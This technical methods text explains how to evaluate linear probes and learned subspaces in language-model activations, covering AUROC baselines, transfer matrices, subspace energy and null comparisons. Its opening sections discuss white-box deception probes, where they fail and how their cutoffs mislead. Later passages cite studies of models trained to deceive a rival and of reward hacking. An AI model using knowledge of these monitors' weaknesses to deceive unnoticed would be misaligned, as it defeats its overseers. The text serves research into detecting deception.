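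That 1 per cent rate doesn't apply to honest responses in the insider-trading scenario, where even an honest reply discusses the trade. If the lowest figures, an AUROC of 0.96 and a recall of 95 per cent, came from the same dataset, and honest and deceptive scores were both normally distributed with equal spread, the cutoff would flag about 20 per cent of the honest responses. The team noted that the probe fires far less on unrelated chat, and that it may partly detect text about deception rather than deception itself. It also fired on honest confessions of earlier deception.

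Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues call white-box probes promising but their current performance "insufficient as a robust defence against deception". According to *Did you lie?* (2026), they also warn that the cutoff is unstable and that small changes, such as using a different layer, greatly alter recall. The re-implementation in *Did you lie?* matched the published performance only when it set the cutoff at the 99th percentile of single-token scores pooled over all the chat responses, as the released code does. The published description instead averages the token scores within each response and takes the 99th percentile of those averages. Averages vary less than single-token scores, so the pooled cutoff is usually stricter, and the false-positive rate per response is probably not 1 per cent.

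*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* objects that the deception results lack two controls, a random direction and a classifier that uses only the words. The objection is reasonable for test sets where the honest and deceptive replies differ in wording, because a word-based classifier might also do well on them. The high AUROCs may also depend on model size, since Bajwa and Poesio reached only 0.706 with an 8B model on role-playing data where the original probe scored 0.964.

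### How much 20 pairs can establish

Suppose a direction orders 15 of 20 held-out pairs correctly. If each pair were an independent coin toss, the probability of 15 or more successes would be

$$\frac{1}{2^{20}}\sum_{k=15}^{20}\binom{20}{k} = \frac{21{,}700}{1{,}048{,}576} \approx 0.02.$$

The exact 95 per cent confidence interval for the true share runs from about 51 to 91 per cent, so the direction probably does better than chance, but it could be nearly useless or very good.

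However, held-out pairs are rarely independent. Suppose the 20 pairs come from four templates with five pairs each, and the pairs from each template are either all correct or all wrong. Then 15 correct pairs amount to three correct templates out of four, and the probability of doing at least that well by chance is 5/16, or 31 per cent.

To allow for this, the tester can resample whole templates or sources, drawing as many as the test contains, with replacement, and recomputing the score on all the pairs from those drawn. The middle 95 per cent of the scores from a few thousand repetitions gives an interval. With only a handful of sources this interval tends to be too narrow, and a sign-flip test on the sources is safer. This test averages the signed projections within each source, then computes how often giving those averages random signs would produce an overall average at least as high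 as the observed one. With $K$ sources the smallest possible one-sided p-value is $1/2^K$, so four sources can't reach 0.05 however many pairs they contain, and five can reach it, at 0.03, only if all five averages are positive.

Even with plenty of independent pairs, 0.5 may be too low a baseline for AUROC. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, random directions averaged 0.71 on the test set when they went through the same 17-layer search as the real direction. A random direction usually has a small component along the property, and the search picks a layer where that component happens to help. The real direction's 0.952 is still well above 0.71, but a score of 0.75 from the same procedure would have been very weak evidence of generalisation.

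### An AUROC well below 0.5

A direction with an AUROC of 0.1 on a reasonable number of independent examples ranks them in nearly the reverse of the correct order, so it must track something related to the property. The usual explanation is that two properties were positively correlated in the fitting data but are uncorrelated or negatively correlated in the test data.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives a clear example, using models trained by reward to deceive a rival. The models were supposed to give the true answer on trials with an ally and the false answer on trials with a rival. A truth probe fitted only on ally trials had an AUROC of 0.006 on held-out rival trials. In its fitting data, the true answer was always the prescribed one, and the same probe scored 0.994 as a detector of the prescribed answer. A probe fitted on both kinds of trial ranked truth perfectly, so the activations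 did contain the information.

Flipping the sign would give an AUROC of 0.994 for truth, but the flipped probe would rank the ally trials backwards, and someone with a new kind of trial and no labels wouldn't know which sign to use. Picking whichever sign scores higher also makes noise look like signal. With 50 positives and 50 negatives, a useless direction has an average AUROC of 0.5, but this rises to about 0.55 if the tester always picks the higher-scoring sign. If a tester believes the sign should be reversed, the reversed direction is a new hypothesis that needs to be tested on another source.

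### Reading a transfer matrix

Scores from several datasets fit naturally in a matrix, with a row for each dataset used to learn a direction and a column for each dataset used to test it. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, use such a matrix to study how language models weigh conflicting sources. The models read a workplace discussion in which four sources disagree about a number, such as a customer retention rate. Fabricated statistics, including an impossibly narrow confidence interval, swayed the models nearly as much as valid ones.

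Pradhan and Goley fitted two difference-of-means probes in each of three domains. The methodology probe contrasts a suitable analysis with technical jargon that doesn't fit the task. The numerics probe contrasts valid statistics with impossible ones while keeping the description of the method the same. The table gives AUROCs for Qwen 32B at layer 8. The methodology rows come from the full discussions, and the numerics rows come from claims presented to the model on their own.

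| Probe and fitting domain | Tested on venture capital | Tested on marketing | Tested on public health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methodology, venture capital | – | 0.985 | 0.712 |
| Methodology, marketing | 0.977 | – | 0.911 |
| Methodology, public health | 0.578 | 0.818 | – |
| Numerics, venture capital | – | 0.78 | 0.26 |
| Numerics, marketing | 1.00 | – | 0.33 |
| Numerics, public health | 0.00 | 0.00 | – |

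The methodology probe's average transfer score is 0.83 in Qwen and 0.92 in OLMo 3.1, the other model tested. Directions fitted on public health transfer worst to the other domains, but the direction fitted on marketing works well on public health. The public-health activations therefore contain the distinction, but the direction fitted on them probably picks up something else as well. One possibility is jargon, because the suitable analysis contains more of it than the unsuitable one in public health and less in the other two domains. When Pradhan and Goley removed the direction that tracks jargon density, transfer from public health to venture capital rose from 0.578 to 0.994.

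In the full discussions, the numerics probe hardly transfers to other domains, averaging 0.52 in Qwen and 0.56 in OLMo. On the diagonal of the matrix, which holds scores within each domain, OLMo's numerics probe scored 0.995 for venture capital. The activations therefore did contain information about the impossible interval there, though the direction was of little use in the other domains.

The results on isolated claims are harder to interpret. For Qwen, the plain AUROCs average 0.40. Pradhan and Goley summarise the results with the larger of the AUROC and one minus the AUROC, which averages 0.87 and looks like strong transfer. They print the plain values too, and elsewhere in the study they say that an unsigned AUROC doesn't measure transfer. By that standard, the numerics probe transfers between venture capital and marketing, which share a direction, but fails in every pair that involves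 public health. The direction fitted on public health ranks both other domains completely backwards.

Each domain also has one kind of planted error, which in public health is a change to two characters of a correlation coefficient. An AUROC of 0.00 therefore compares only one error with another, even though repeating each error across many prompts makes the result look very certain. The methodology contrast replaces the whole description of the analysis, so a probe has many more differences to use. The six transfers in each matrix share three domains, so they aren't independent tests, and the 95 per cent interval of 0.71 to 0.94 for Qwen's methodology average may well be too narrow.

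## Measuring how much of a held-out difference lies in the learned subspace

Subspace energy is the fraction of a difference vector's squared length that lies inside the learned subspace. For a given difference along the learned direction, it falls as the two activations in a pair differ more along the thousands of perpendicular directions. AUROC and the share of pairs ordered correctly don't reflect those other differences because they depend only on how examples score along the learned direction.

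### Definition

Let $U$ be a matrix whose $k$ columns are mutually perpendicular unit vectors that span the learned subspace. The subspace energy of a difference vector $\delta$ is

$$E(\delta) = \frac{\lVert U^\top \delta \rVert^2}{\lVert \delta \rVert^2}.$$

The product $U^\top \delta$ contains the $k$ coordinates of $\delta$ inside the subspace. The energy is 0 for a difference perpendicular to the subspace and 1 for a difference entirely inside it. With a single direction, the energy is the squared cosine of the angle between the direction and the difference. For example, the difference $(3,4)$ has squared length 25, of which 9 lies along the direction $(1,0)$, so the energy is 36 per cent and the cosine is 0.6.

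The columns have to be perpendicular, but the weight vectors of several probes usually aren't. If two unit vectors have a cosine of 0.8, a difference that points along one of them has an "energy" of $1 + 0.64 = 1.64$, because the formula counts the overlap twice. A QR decomposition or an SVD of the weight vectors gives a perpendicular basis for the same subspace.

The measure has several names. Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, call it capture and apply it to the difference between a model's activations for the same mathematics problem in two languages. *Keep It CALM* (2026), which studies the removal of unsafe concepts from image generators, uses the same formula on text embeddings and calls it captured energy. Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, reports the projected length without squaring it, which gives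 much larger numbers. For a random subspace of 24 directions among 290,000 network weights, the unsquared fraction is about 0.9 per cent and the squared one about 0.008 per cent.

### Averaging over pairs

With $m$ held-out pairs, a tester can average the fractions or divide the total squared length inside the subspace by the total squared length:

$$E_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{\lVert U^\top \delta_i \rVert^2}{\lVert \delta_i \rVert^2}, \qquad E_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{\sum_i \lVert U^\top \delta_i \rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert \delta_i \rVert^2}.$$

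The mean energy and the pooled energy are equal when all the differences have the same length, but otherwise they can differ greatly. Suppose one difference has length 1 and an energy of 80 per cent, and another has length 10 and an energy of 2 per cent. The mean is 41 per cent. The pooled energy is $(0.8 + 2)/101$, or 2.8 per cent, because the long difference accounts for 100 of the 101 units of squared length.

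Punglia and colleagues use the mean, so every problem and every pair of languages counts equally. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) use the pooled version in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*. Their vectors are gradients, which describe how a small change to an activation would affect the model's prediction error, and pooling gives more weight to the tokens where the error is most sensitive to such changes. For contrastive pairs the mean is usually better, since a few pairs with unusually long differences can't dominate it. If the mean and the pooled figure are far apart, the longest differences are worth examining individually.

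### Why raw activations give a different answer

Activations from one layer often share a large average component. Subtracting one activation from another removes this component, but it remains in each raw activation. Suppose the average activation has length 10 along one axis, and the property moves positive examples by $+1$ and negative examples by $-1$ along a perpendicular axis. Measured by squared length, the property's axis then holds 100 per cent of every difference between a positive and a negative example, but only $1/101$, or about 1 per cent, of every raw activation. A subspace containing only the shared axis would hold about 99 per cent of every activation and none of any difference.

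Subtracting the average activation first only partly solves the problem. In this example, it raises the share of the raw activations' energy along the property's axis to 100 per cent for both positive and negative examples, so we can't use that share to tell them apart.

In *Discovering a Shared Logical Subspace*, Fang, Thai and Lei (2026) fitted a 32-dimensional subspace in which a model's activations for a proof in ordinary language correlate most strongly with its activations for the same proof in symbols. They computed the energy of activations in this subspace without subtracting the average activation, averaged it over all the tokens of a model's reasoning, and used the result to predict whether the final answer was correct. The signal was weak, with AUROC peaking at about 0.65 in Llama 3.1 8B. The names of entities and concepts had higher energy than negations and quantifiers. This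 difference fits Fang and colleagues' view that the subspace encodes meaning as well as logical structure, and it also suggests that a change in average energy could come from a change in vocabulary.

### Running the test

1. Divide the pairs by source into fitting, validation and test sets, and settle the layer and token position without using the test set.
2. Subtract the negative activation from the positive one in each fitting pair, and stack the differences as the rows of a matrix $D$.
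3. Compute the SVD of $D$ without first subtracting the average difference. Keep the right singular vectors in order. Also keep the average difference scaled to length one, as the signed direction $v$.
4. Compute the energy of the validation differences in the first $k$ singular vectors for several values of $k$, and fix $k$.
5. Compute the test differences and their energies in the first $k$ vectors.
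6. Report the mean energy together with $k$, the number of coordinates $d$ and the number of fitting pairs. Next to it, report the share of test pairs with $v \cdot \delta > 0$ and the average signed cosine, $v \cdot \delta / \lVert \delta \rVert$.

When $k = 1$, $v$ itself can serve as the basis.

Step 3 keeps the average because subtracting it, as standard PCA does, would discard the shift common to all pairs. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) does subtract it, which suits its aim of describing the main ways contrasts vary. But subtracting the average could leave the held-out energy near chance for a property that moves every activation the same way. One of the two methods in Punglia and colleagues also subtracts an average, but with less risk because it first expresses each translation relative to the average over all eleven languages, which leaves almost no common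 shift to lose.

The signed results in step 6 are necessary because $\delta$ and $-\delta$ have the same energy. The table shows three test sets for the direction $(1,0)$.

| Test differences | Mean energy | Average signed cosine | Pairs ordered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| All $(3,4)$ | 36% | 0.6 | 100% |
| All $(-3,4)$ | 36% | −0.6 | 0% |
| Half of each | 36% | 0 | 50% |

The energy alone can't distinguish a perfect direction from a reversed or useless one. For a single direction, the mean energy equals the square of the average signed cosine plus the variance of the signed cosines. The squared average accounts for all of the 0.36 in the first two rows, while the variance accounts for all of it in the last row. If the energy is well above the squared average cosine, the pairs don't move consistently along the direction.

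Some studies report only the signed check. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), a study of reward hacking, fitted a direction for each of three concepts on 60 sentence pairs and tested it on 20 held-out pairs. All 20 were ordered correctly for every concept at every layer examined. This is good evidence that the sign is consistent on pairs of the same kind, but the energy could still be close to zero.

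### The chance level for isotropic noise

Suppose the subspace is fixed and a new difference is isotropic noise, equally likely to point anywhere. Such a vector has independent standard normal coordinates $g_1, \dots, g_d$. Rotating the space doesn't change its distribution, so the subspace can be the span of the first $k$ axes, and the energy is

$$E = \frac{g_1^2 + \dots + g_k^2}{g_1^2 + \dots + g_d^2}.$$

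Each coordinate contributes a share $g_i^2 / \sum_j g_j^2$. The $d$ shares add up to 1 and have equal means by symmetry, so each averages $1/d$, and the mean energy is $k/d$.

The numerator has a chi-squared distribution with $k$ degrees of freedom. The remaining part of the denominator has an independent chi-squared distribution with $d-k$. A ratio of the form $A/(A+B)$ with these ingredients follows a Beta distribution:

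$$E \sim \text{Beta}\!\left(\frac{k}{2}, \frac{d-k}{2}\right).$$

*Phase retrieval by random binary questions* (2019) uses this argument for a subspace with half the available dimensions, but the argument works for any $k$. With $d = 4{,}096$, the distribution gives the following values.

| Rank $k$ | Mean energy of a noise vector | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00024 | 0.0016 |
| 10 | 0.0024 | 0.0057 |
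| 100 | 0.024 | 0.033 |

The 99th percentile of the energy is nearly seven times the mean for a single direction, but only about a third higher than the mean for 100 directions. *Gradient Descent with Stochastic Subspaces via Persistence of Memory* (2026) states a bound that explains this pattern. The chance that the energy differs from its mean by more than a given percentage falls exponentially with the rank of the subspace, regardless of the number of coordinates. Averaging over pairs also narrows the distribution. For 20 independent noise pairs and one direction, the 99th percentile of the mean energy is about 0.00046.

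If the subspace is random and the vectors are fixed, the expected energy is again $k/d$. Wang and colleagues prove this for the pooled energy of any set of vectors, however unevenly they are distributed. Punglia and colleagues tested random subspaces on real activations from Qwen2.5 7B, which have 3,584 coordinates. Subspaces of rank 10, 20 and 100 contained 0.28, 0.56 and 2.76 per cent of the energy in the translation differences, close to the predicted 0.28, 0.56 and 2.79 per cent.

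A fitted subspace isn't random, however, and activations vary far more in some directions than in others, so the fraction of a difference that lies in the subspace can be much larger than $k/d$ even when the difference is unrelated to the property.

Wang and colleagues express energy relative to chance as $\log_2 \frac{E}{k/d}$, so 0 is the chance level and each additional unit doubles the energy. This helps when comparing subspaces of different rank, but it can make a small fraction look large. A single direction that holds 2.6 per cent of a difference in 4,096 dimensions has 106 times the chance level of energy and scores 6.7. Their "Concept Energy" is this logarithm minus the same logarithm for a probe trained on random labels, so it can be negative and isn't a fraction.

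### Why the fitting pairs have too much energy

The fitting pairs exceed $k/d$ even when they are pure noise. Take $n$ noise vectors with $d$ standard normal coordinates each, where $d$ is much larger than $n$, and let $\bar\delta$ be their average. Its squared length is about $d/n$. The product $\delta_i \cdot \bar\delta$ is also about $d/n$, because $\delta_i$ makes up one $n$th of the average and its product with itself is about $d$. The energy of $\delta_i$ along the average is therefore

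$$\frac{(\delta_i \cdot \bar\delta)^2}{\lVert \bar\delta \rVert^2 \, \lVert \delta_i \rVert^2} \approx \frac{(d/n)^2}{(d/n)\, d} = \frac{1}{n}.$$

With 20 pairs, the in-sample energy is 5 per cent, about 200 times the 0.024 per cent that a new noise pair would have in 4,096 dimensions. The in-sample energy doesn't depend on $d$, but the chance level falls as $d$ grows, so the ratio looks even more impressive in a model with longer activation vectors.

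SVD inflates the energy further because its leading directions are the ones that hold the most energy from the fitting differences. For 20 noise vectors, the first singular vector holds about 5.7 per cent of their energy and the first ten together hold about 53 per cent. A basis of rank 20 holds all of it because it spans every fitting vector. New noise pairs would have only 0.5 per cent of their energy in the same basis.

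This kind of inflation can also affect summaries built from several subspaces. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, contrasted reckless with cautious personas in a Qwen model and fitted a rank-4 subspace in each of four domains. A shared core contained 89 to 94 per cent of each domain's subspace. If this core has rank 8, like the shared cores that Nadaf compares elsewhere, and comes from an SVD of the four subspaces' 16 basis vectors, it would contain at least half of each subspace on average even if the subspaces had nothing in common. The baseline for the 89 to 94 per cent would then be at least 50 per cent. Nadaf also compared the subspaces in pairs and found an average overlap of 51 per cent, against a chance level of 4/5,120, or 0.08 per cent. The 51 per cent is much stronger evidence than the 89 to 94 per cent, because neither subspace in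 a pair was fitted on the other's data.

With more pairs, the inflation becomes negligible. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) studied directions added to activations to change a model's behaviour. He measured the cosine between each fitting difference and the average of them all, and found that higher cosines predict more reliable steering. The square of this cosine is an in-sample energy, and with his usual 250 pairs, noise adds only about 0.4 percentage points to it.

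### A planted signal

A simulated case with a known answer shows how in-sample and held-out energy behave when the pairs do share a direction. Let every difference be

$$\delta_i = \sqrt{\rho}\, t + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $t$ is the true unit direction, $\rho = 0.05$, and $\varepsilon_i$ is isotropic noise in 4,096 dimensions with an average squared length of 0.95. The true direction therefore holds about 5 per cent of each difference.

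If we fit a direction by averaging the differences from 20 pairs, the signal's squared length stays at 0.05 because the signal is the same in every pair. Averaging divides the noise's squared length by 20, which leaves 0.0475. The average therefore has a squared length of 0.0975, of which only 51 per cent is signal, and the fitted direction is about 44 degrees from the true one.

For a pair used in the fit, the dot product with the average is about $0.05 + 0.0475 = 0.0975$, where the second term comes from the pair's own noise. The energy is therefore $0.0975^2/0.0975$, or 9.75 per cent, and chance overlap with the other pairs' noise raises it to about 9.8 per cent. For a new pair, only the signal contributes to the dot product, so the energy is $0.05^2/0.0975 = 2.56$ per cent. The new pair's own noise adds about 0.02 percentage points, bringing it to about 2.6 per cent. The in-sample figure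 is nearly double the true 5 per cent, and the held-out figure is about half of it.

The direction nevertheless orders almost every new pair correctly. The signed projection of a new pair averages $0.05/\sqrt{0.0975} = 0.160$, and the noise along any one direction has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.95/4096} = 0.0152$. A pair would have to fall about 10.5 standard deviations below the average to be ordered wrongly. Nearly all the noise is perpendicular to the direction, so it lowers the fraction of energy along the direction without affecting the score.

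For any number of fitting pairs $n$, the two energies are approximately

$$E_{\text{in}} \approx \rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}, \qquad E_{\text{out}} \approx \frac{\rho^2}{\rho + (1-\rho)/n} + \frac{1-\rho}{d}.$$

As $n$ grows, the noise in the average shrinks and both figures approach 5 per cent, one from above and the other from below.

| Fitting pairs | In-sample energy | Held-out energy | Average projection of a new pair, in standard deviations |
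|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24.0% | 1.1% | 6.7 |
| 10 | 14.5% | 1.7% | 8.6 |
| 20 | 9.8% | 2.6% | 10.5 |
| 100 | 6.0% | 4.2% | 13.5 |
| 1,000 | 5.1% | 4.9% | 14.5 |

Apart from the small $1/d$ term, the product of the two energies is $\rho^2$, so their geometric mean estimates the true share. With 20 pairs, the estimate is $\sqrt{0.098 \times 0.026} \approx 0.05$. This works only if the noise is isotropic and the new pairs contain the same signal as the fitting pairs, but it gives a rough idea of how much adding data could help.

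Averaging the test differences before computing the energy gives a much higher figure. The average of 20 new pairs is also 51 per cent signal, so its energy along the fitted direction is about $0.51^2$, or 26 per cent, ten times the mean energy of the individual pairs. Both figures are correct, but the higher one measures how well two averages agree, so a report should state which one it gives.

Braun provides some evidence on how many pairs real data require. For most of his datasets, the cosine between a direction fitted on 100 pairs and a reference fitted on 500 was above 0.9, and with 150 pairs above 0.95. If the part of each difference outside the reference direction behaved like isotropic noise, the 100-pair direction would capture at least 81 per cent of the held-out energy that the reference captures, and the 150-pair direction at least 90 per cent. The planted example gave a similar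 result, with 84 per cent of the maximum at 100 pairs.

Held-out energy can be low for reasons other than a shortage of fitting pairs. Punglia and colleagues fitted a rank-10 subspace on 3,750 competition problems and found that it held 47.9 per cent of the energy in the translation differences for 3,750 other problems from the same collection. When they refitted it on all 7,500 problems and tested it on 250 grade-school problems, the figure at the same layer was 35.2 per cent. Fitting noise can't explain the fall, because the second subspace was fitted on twice as much data. The translation differences for the grade-school problems probably point in partly different directions.

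### Choosing the rank

Energy can only rise as $k$ increases, so choosing the rank with the highest energy would always select the largest available. A common rule, used in *Latent Reasoning Does Not Lack Signal, It Lacks Invariance* (2026), is to keep enough directions to retain a set fraction of the variance in the fitting differences. With few pairs, the rank this rule selects depends mostly on the number of pairs. Applied to 20 noise vectors with a target of 90 per cent, the rule selects 18 directions, which hold only 0.44 per cent of a new noise vector's energy.

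The planted example shows why the validation set is a better guide to choosing $k$. With 20 fitting pairs, increasing $k$ from 1 to 20 raises the in-sample energy from 9.8 to 100 per cent. The held-out energy rises only from 2.6 to 3.0 per cent, no more than 19 arbitrary directions would add. The tester should therefore stop adding singular vectors when the next one raises the validation energy by no more than an arbitrary direction would. Each vector's contribution is easy to calculate because the basis vectors are perpendicular, so the energy is the sum of their separate contributions.

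The number of values a property can take also suggests an upper limit on the subspace's rank. A property with two values, such as honest or dishonest, needs only one direction if it shifts all activations the same way. Wang and colleagues use $C-1$ directions for a probe with $C$ classes, and the average activations for eleven languages can differ along at most ten directions. A higher rank needs justification, such as a clear gain on a validation source excluded from the fitting data.

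On real activations, the gain from each added direction may shrink without ever falling to $1/d$. In the competition problems that Punglia and colleagues held out, energy rose from 47.9 per cent at rank 10 to 56.5 per cent at rank 20 and 74.0 per cent at rank 100. The first ten directions added 4.8 percentage points each on average, the next ten 0.9 and the last eighty 0.2. Since 0.2 points is still about eight times what a random direction adds, a tester who stopped only when gains fell to $1/d$ would go past rank 100. Many of these later directions may be ones along which all activations vary a lot.

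The tester also cannot capture all the information about the property by adding directions to the subspace. Punglia and colleagues removed subspaces of up to 100 dimensions from the activations and trained a new classifier to identify the language from what was left. Its accuracy was above 99.7 per cent in every setting. The part of a difference outside the subspace can therefore be enough to identify the property, even when the energy inside is high.

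## Setting a threshold for subspace energy

A held-out energy of 5 per cent is far above the chance level for isotropic noise in 4,096 dimensions, but a direction fitted on pure noise can reach it if the noise is as uneven as real activations tend to be. No fixed cutoff works in both cases. The energy that an unrelated subspace captures depends on its rank, the number of coordinates, the layer, the fitting method, the number of fitting pairs and, above all, how unevenly activations vary. The tester therefore has to measure the chance level for each test.

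### The chance level when activations vary unevenly

Suppose that difference vectors contain no signal and have an average of zero, with variances $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_d$ along their principal components. Draw two of them independently. Treat the first, $u$, as the learned direction and the second, $\delta$, as a held-out difference. Along each component, the product $u_i \delta_i$ has mean 0 and variance $\lambda_i^2$, so

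$$\mathbb{E}\big[(u \cdot \delta)^2\big] = \sum_i \lambda_i^2.$$

Each vector has an expected squared length of $\sum_i \lambda_i$. Dividing by both squared lengths gives the approximate energy:

$$E_{\text{chance}} \approx \frac{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}{\big(\sum_i \lambda_i\big)^2} = \frac{1}{\text{PR}}, \qquad \text{PR} = \frac{\big(\sum_i \lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

PR is the participation ratio, which measures how many directions the variation effectively occupies. It equals $m$ when $m$ directions have equal variance and the rest have none. Isotropic noise has a PR of $d$, so its chance level is $1/d$. A PR of 100 gives a chance level of 1 per cent, about 41 times the isotropic level at $d = 4{,}096$. For a subspace of $k$ such directions, the chance level is roughly $k/\text{PR}$ when $k$ is much smaller than PR, and lower when a few directions dominate.

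Fitting on more pairs doesn't lower this level. The average of 1,000 noise differences is shorter than a single one, but its direction has the same distribution. With SVD, fitting on more pairs raises the level, because the first singular vector moves towards the axis with the most variance. In the table's example, one axis holds 8 per cent of the variance and 235 others share the rest equally, which gives a participation ratio of 100. The table shows what share of the total squared length of new noise differences would lie along each kind of direction.

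| How the direction was obtained | Average energy |
|---|---|
| Drawn uniformly from all 4,096 dimensions | 0.024% |
| Average of any number of noise differences | about 1% |
| First singular vector of 20 noise differences | about 5% |
| First singular vector of 200 noise differences | about 7.5% |
| The dominant axis itself | 8% |

Some layers are far more uneven than this. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured raw activations in the middle layers of ten language models and found that the first principal component holds between 70 and 99.9 per cent of the variance. The cause is a few coordinates that take enormous values at certain tokens. If the activations were normally distributed, a direction drawn with the same covariance would hold about a third of the variance on average at the lower end of that range and 96 per cent at the upper end.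 (The $1/\text{PR}$ approximation is too high when one axis dominates this much.)

The choice of tokens can greatly change the dominant component's share. When Delisle and Tan left out the first token position, the share fell from 97 to 3 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B but stayed at 99.7 per cent in Qwen2.5 7B. Differences within a pair may be less extreme. The participation ratio should therefore be calculated from difference vectors at the layer and token position under test.

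Estimating $1/\text{PR}$ also takes many vectors. With $n$ vectors, the estimate is too high by about $1/n$, so 20 difference vectors would give an estimated chance level of at least 5 per cent even if the true level were close to zero.

### Five null comparisons

Setting a threshold requires a distribution, and the formula gives only an average. The usual way to get a distribution is to repeat the measurement after replacing either the learned subspace or the test differences with something unrelated to the property.

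| Comparison | What it replaces | What a result above it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic random | The subspace, with one drawn uniformly | Coincidence in a space with many coordinates |
| Covariance-matched random | The subspace, with one drawn to vary as activations do | Any typical direction of variation would do as well |
| Shuffled labels | The labels used for fitting | The fitting method produces this energy from any grouping of the examples |
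| Same-class pairs | The test differences, with differences between two examples of one class | The subspace holds this much of any difference between two texts |
| Placebo direction | The contrast used for fitting | Any contrast built in the same way would transfer as well |

The isotropic comparison sets the lowest threshold. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) uses it for text embeddings and treats cosines beyond three standard deviations as significant. In 4,096 dimensions, that cutoff is a cosine of $3/64$, or 0.047, which corresponds to an energy of 0.22 per cent. If the variation were spread evenly over only 100 directions, nearly two thirds of unrelated vectors would exceed this cutoff.

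*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) replaces isotropic baseline directions with the difference between two artificial activations, both sampled with the covariance of real activations. An earlier baseline used the step from a real activation to an artificial one, which always contains the negative of the real activation. This makes the comparison unfair to directions without that component.

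Random subspaces can be matched on more than covariance. *Early Learning Shapes Later Directions Of Representation Change In Continual Learning* (2026) keeps each random subspace's angles to the directions that a classifier uses, randomises everything else and averages over 128 draws. A tester who suspects that a direction transfers only because it partly tracks text length could instead keep the angles to a length direction and randomise everything else.

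#### Shuffled labels

Shuffling the labels tests the whole fitting procedure. *Refit the Probe* (2026) trained control probes on labels shuffled across sequences, with ten permutations for three trained models. On a parity task, where guessing gives 50 per cent, average control accuracy stayed between 49.8 and 50.2 per cent, while the real probes reached at least 99.97 per cent.

Wang and colleagues' Concept Energy already subtracts a random-label score. During the first 32 steps of a model's training, 59 per cent of its values were above zero, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance. The share was 90 per cent from step 64 onwards.

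Shuffling the labels within a contrastive pair swaps its members, which flips the sign of the difference vector. This works for difference of means because random signs cancel most of the shared shift. In the planted-signal example, directions fitted after random flips would capture about 0.27 per cent of a new difference vector's energy on average, compared with 2.6 per cent for the real direction.

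It doesn't work at all for SVD without centring. Let $S$ be a diagonal matrix with $+1$ or $-1$ for each pair. The flipped differences are $SD$, and

$$(SD)^\top (SD) = D^\top S^2 D = D^\top D.$$

The right singular vectors of $D$ depend only on $D^\top D$, which doesn't change when labels are shuffled within pairs. Every shuffle therefore returns the same subspace and the same energy, so even a strong signal would have a p-value of 1. Flipping the signs of the test differences doesn't help, because energy doesn't depend on their sign. Shuffling labels over the whole pool creates pairs of unrelated items, which differ far more in topic and wording than the original pairs. For SVD, the tester should instead fit null subspaces on same-class or placebo pairs.

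#### Same-class pairs and placebo directions

Same-class pairs, used as null pairs, should be matched as closely as the real ones. If each real pair is an honest and a dishonest answer to the same question, each null pair could be two honest answers to that question. The null pairs' energy measures how much of an ordinary difference lies in the subspace when the property stays constant.

However, a subspace that misses the property completely can hold almost as much energy for real pairs as for same-class pairs. Suppose that the subspace holds 5 per cent of the squared length of same-class differences, and that in real pairs the property accounts for 10 per cent of the squared length and ordinary variation for the rest. If the property's shift lies entirely inside the subspace, the energy is $0.9 \times 5 + 10 = 14.5$ per cent. If it lies entirely outside, the energy is $0.9 \times 5 = 4.5$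 per cent, slightly below the null.

A placebo direction is fitted in the same way as the real one, using pairs that match the real pairs in format, number and length but contrast an unrelated concept, such as formal and informal wording. It reveals features that come from the way contrastive pairs are built rather than from the property being tested. For example, if the positive member of every pair follows an unusual instruction, both directions may track unusual instructions. Marks and Tegmark's control direction, based on likely and unlikely text, moved a model's truth judgements almost as much as their truth direction did.

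Estimating a percentile takes more than one placebo. If the real direction is no different from 19 placebos, it has a 1 in 20 chance of having the highest energy of the 20. The placebo concepts also have to be unrelated to the one being tested. Politeness, for example, would be a poor placebo for sycophancy, because its direction would probably overlap with the sycophancy direction and make a real result look weak.

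### A decision rule

1. Build a few hundred null subspaces with the same method, rank and number of pairs as the real one. If the real subspace's layer or rank was the best of several, select each null subspace in the same way.
2. Compute the mean energy of the validation differences in each null subspace, and set the cutoff at the 95th percentile. If several kinds of null are available, use the highest cutoff.
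3. Open the test source and compute the mean energy of its differences in the learned subspace and in the same null subspaces.
4. Estimate a ceiling. Split the test source into two halves that share no items or templates, fit a subspace of the same rank on one half, and measure its energy on the other. Then swap the halves and average the results.
5. Report the energy, the cutoff, the excess over the average null, and the share of the attainable excess:

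$$\text{share} = \frac{E - E_{\text{null}}}{E_{\text{ceiling}} - E_{\text{null}}}.$$

The percentile matters because null directions vary a lot in how much energy they hold. In the example with a dominant axis, a direction made by averaging noise differences holds about 1 per cent of the energy on average, but one in twenty holds more than about 2.3 per cent. Even unlimited validation pairs would not remove this spread, because some of the directions happen to lean towards the dominant axis. Xu compares energy with the average of five random subspaces, which are enough for a ratio but too few for a percentile.

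With a cutoff of 2.3 per cent, the same energy can mean quite different things on three test sources.

| Test source | Energy | Average null | Ceiling | Excess | Share of attainable excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6% | 1% | 11% | 5 points | 50% |
| B | 6% | 1% | 41% | 5 points | 12.5% |
| C | 6% | 5% | 11% | 1 point | 17% |

All three sources pass the cutoff. On source A, the learned subspace captures half as much energy as a subspace fitted on that source would. On source B, most of the contrast lies outside the subspace learned from the fitting data. On source C, passing is weak evidence because unrelated subspaces capture nearly as much energy. Activations there vary in fewer directions than on the validation source, so the cutoff was too low for source C. Step 3 therefore measures the null subspaces again.

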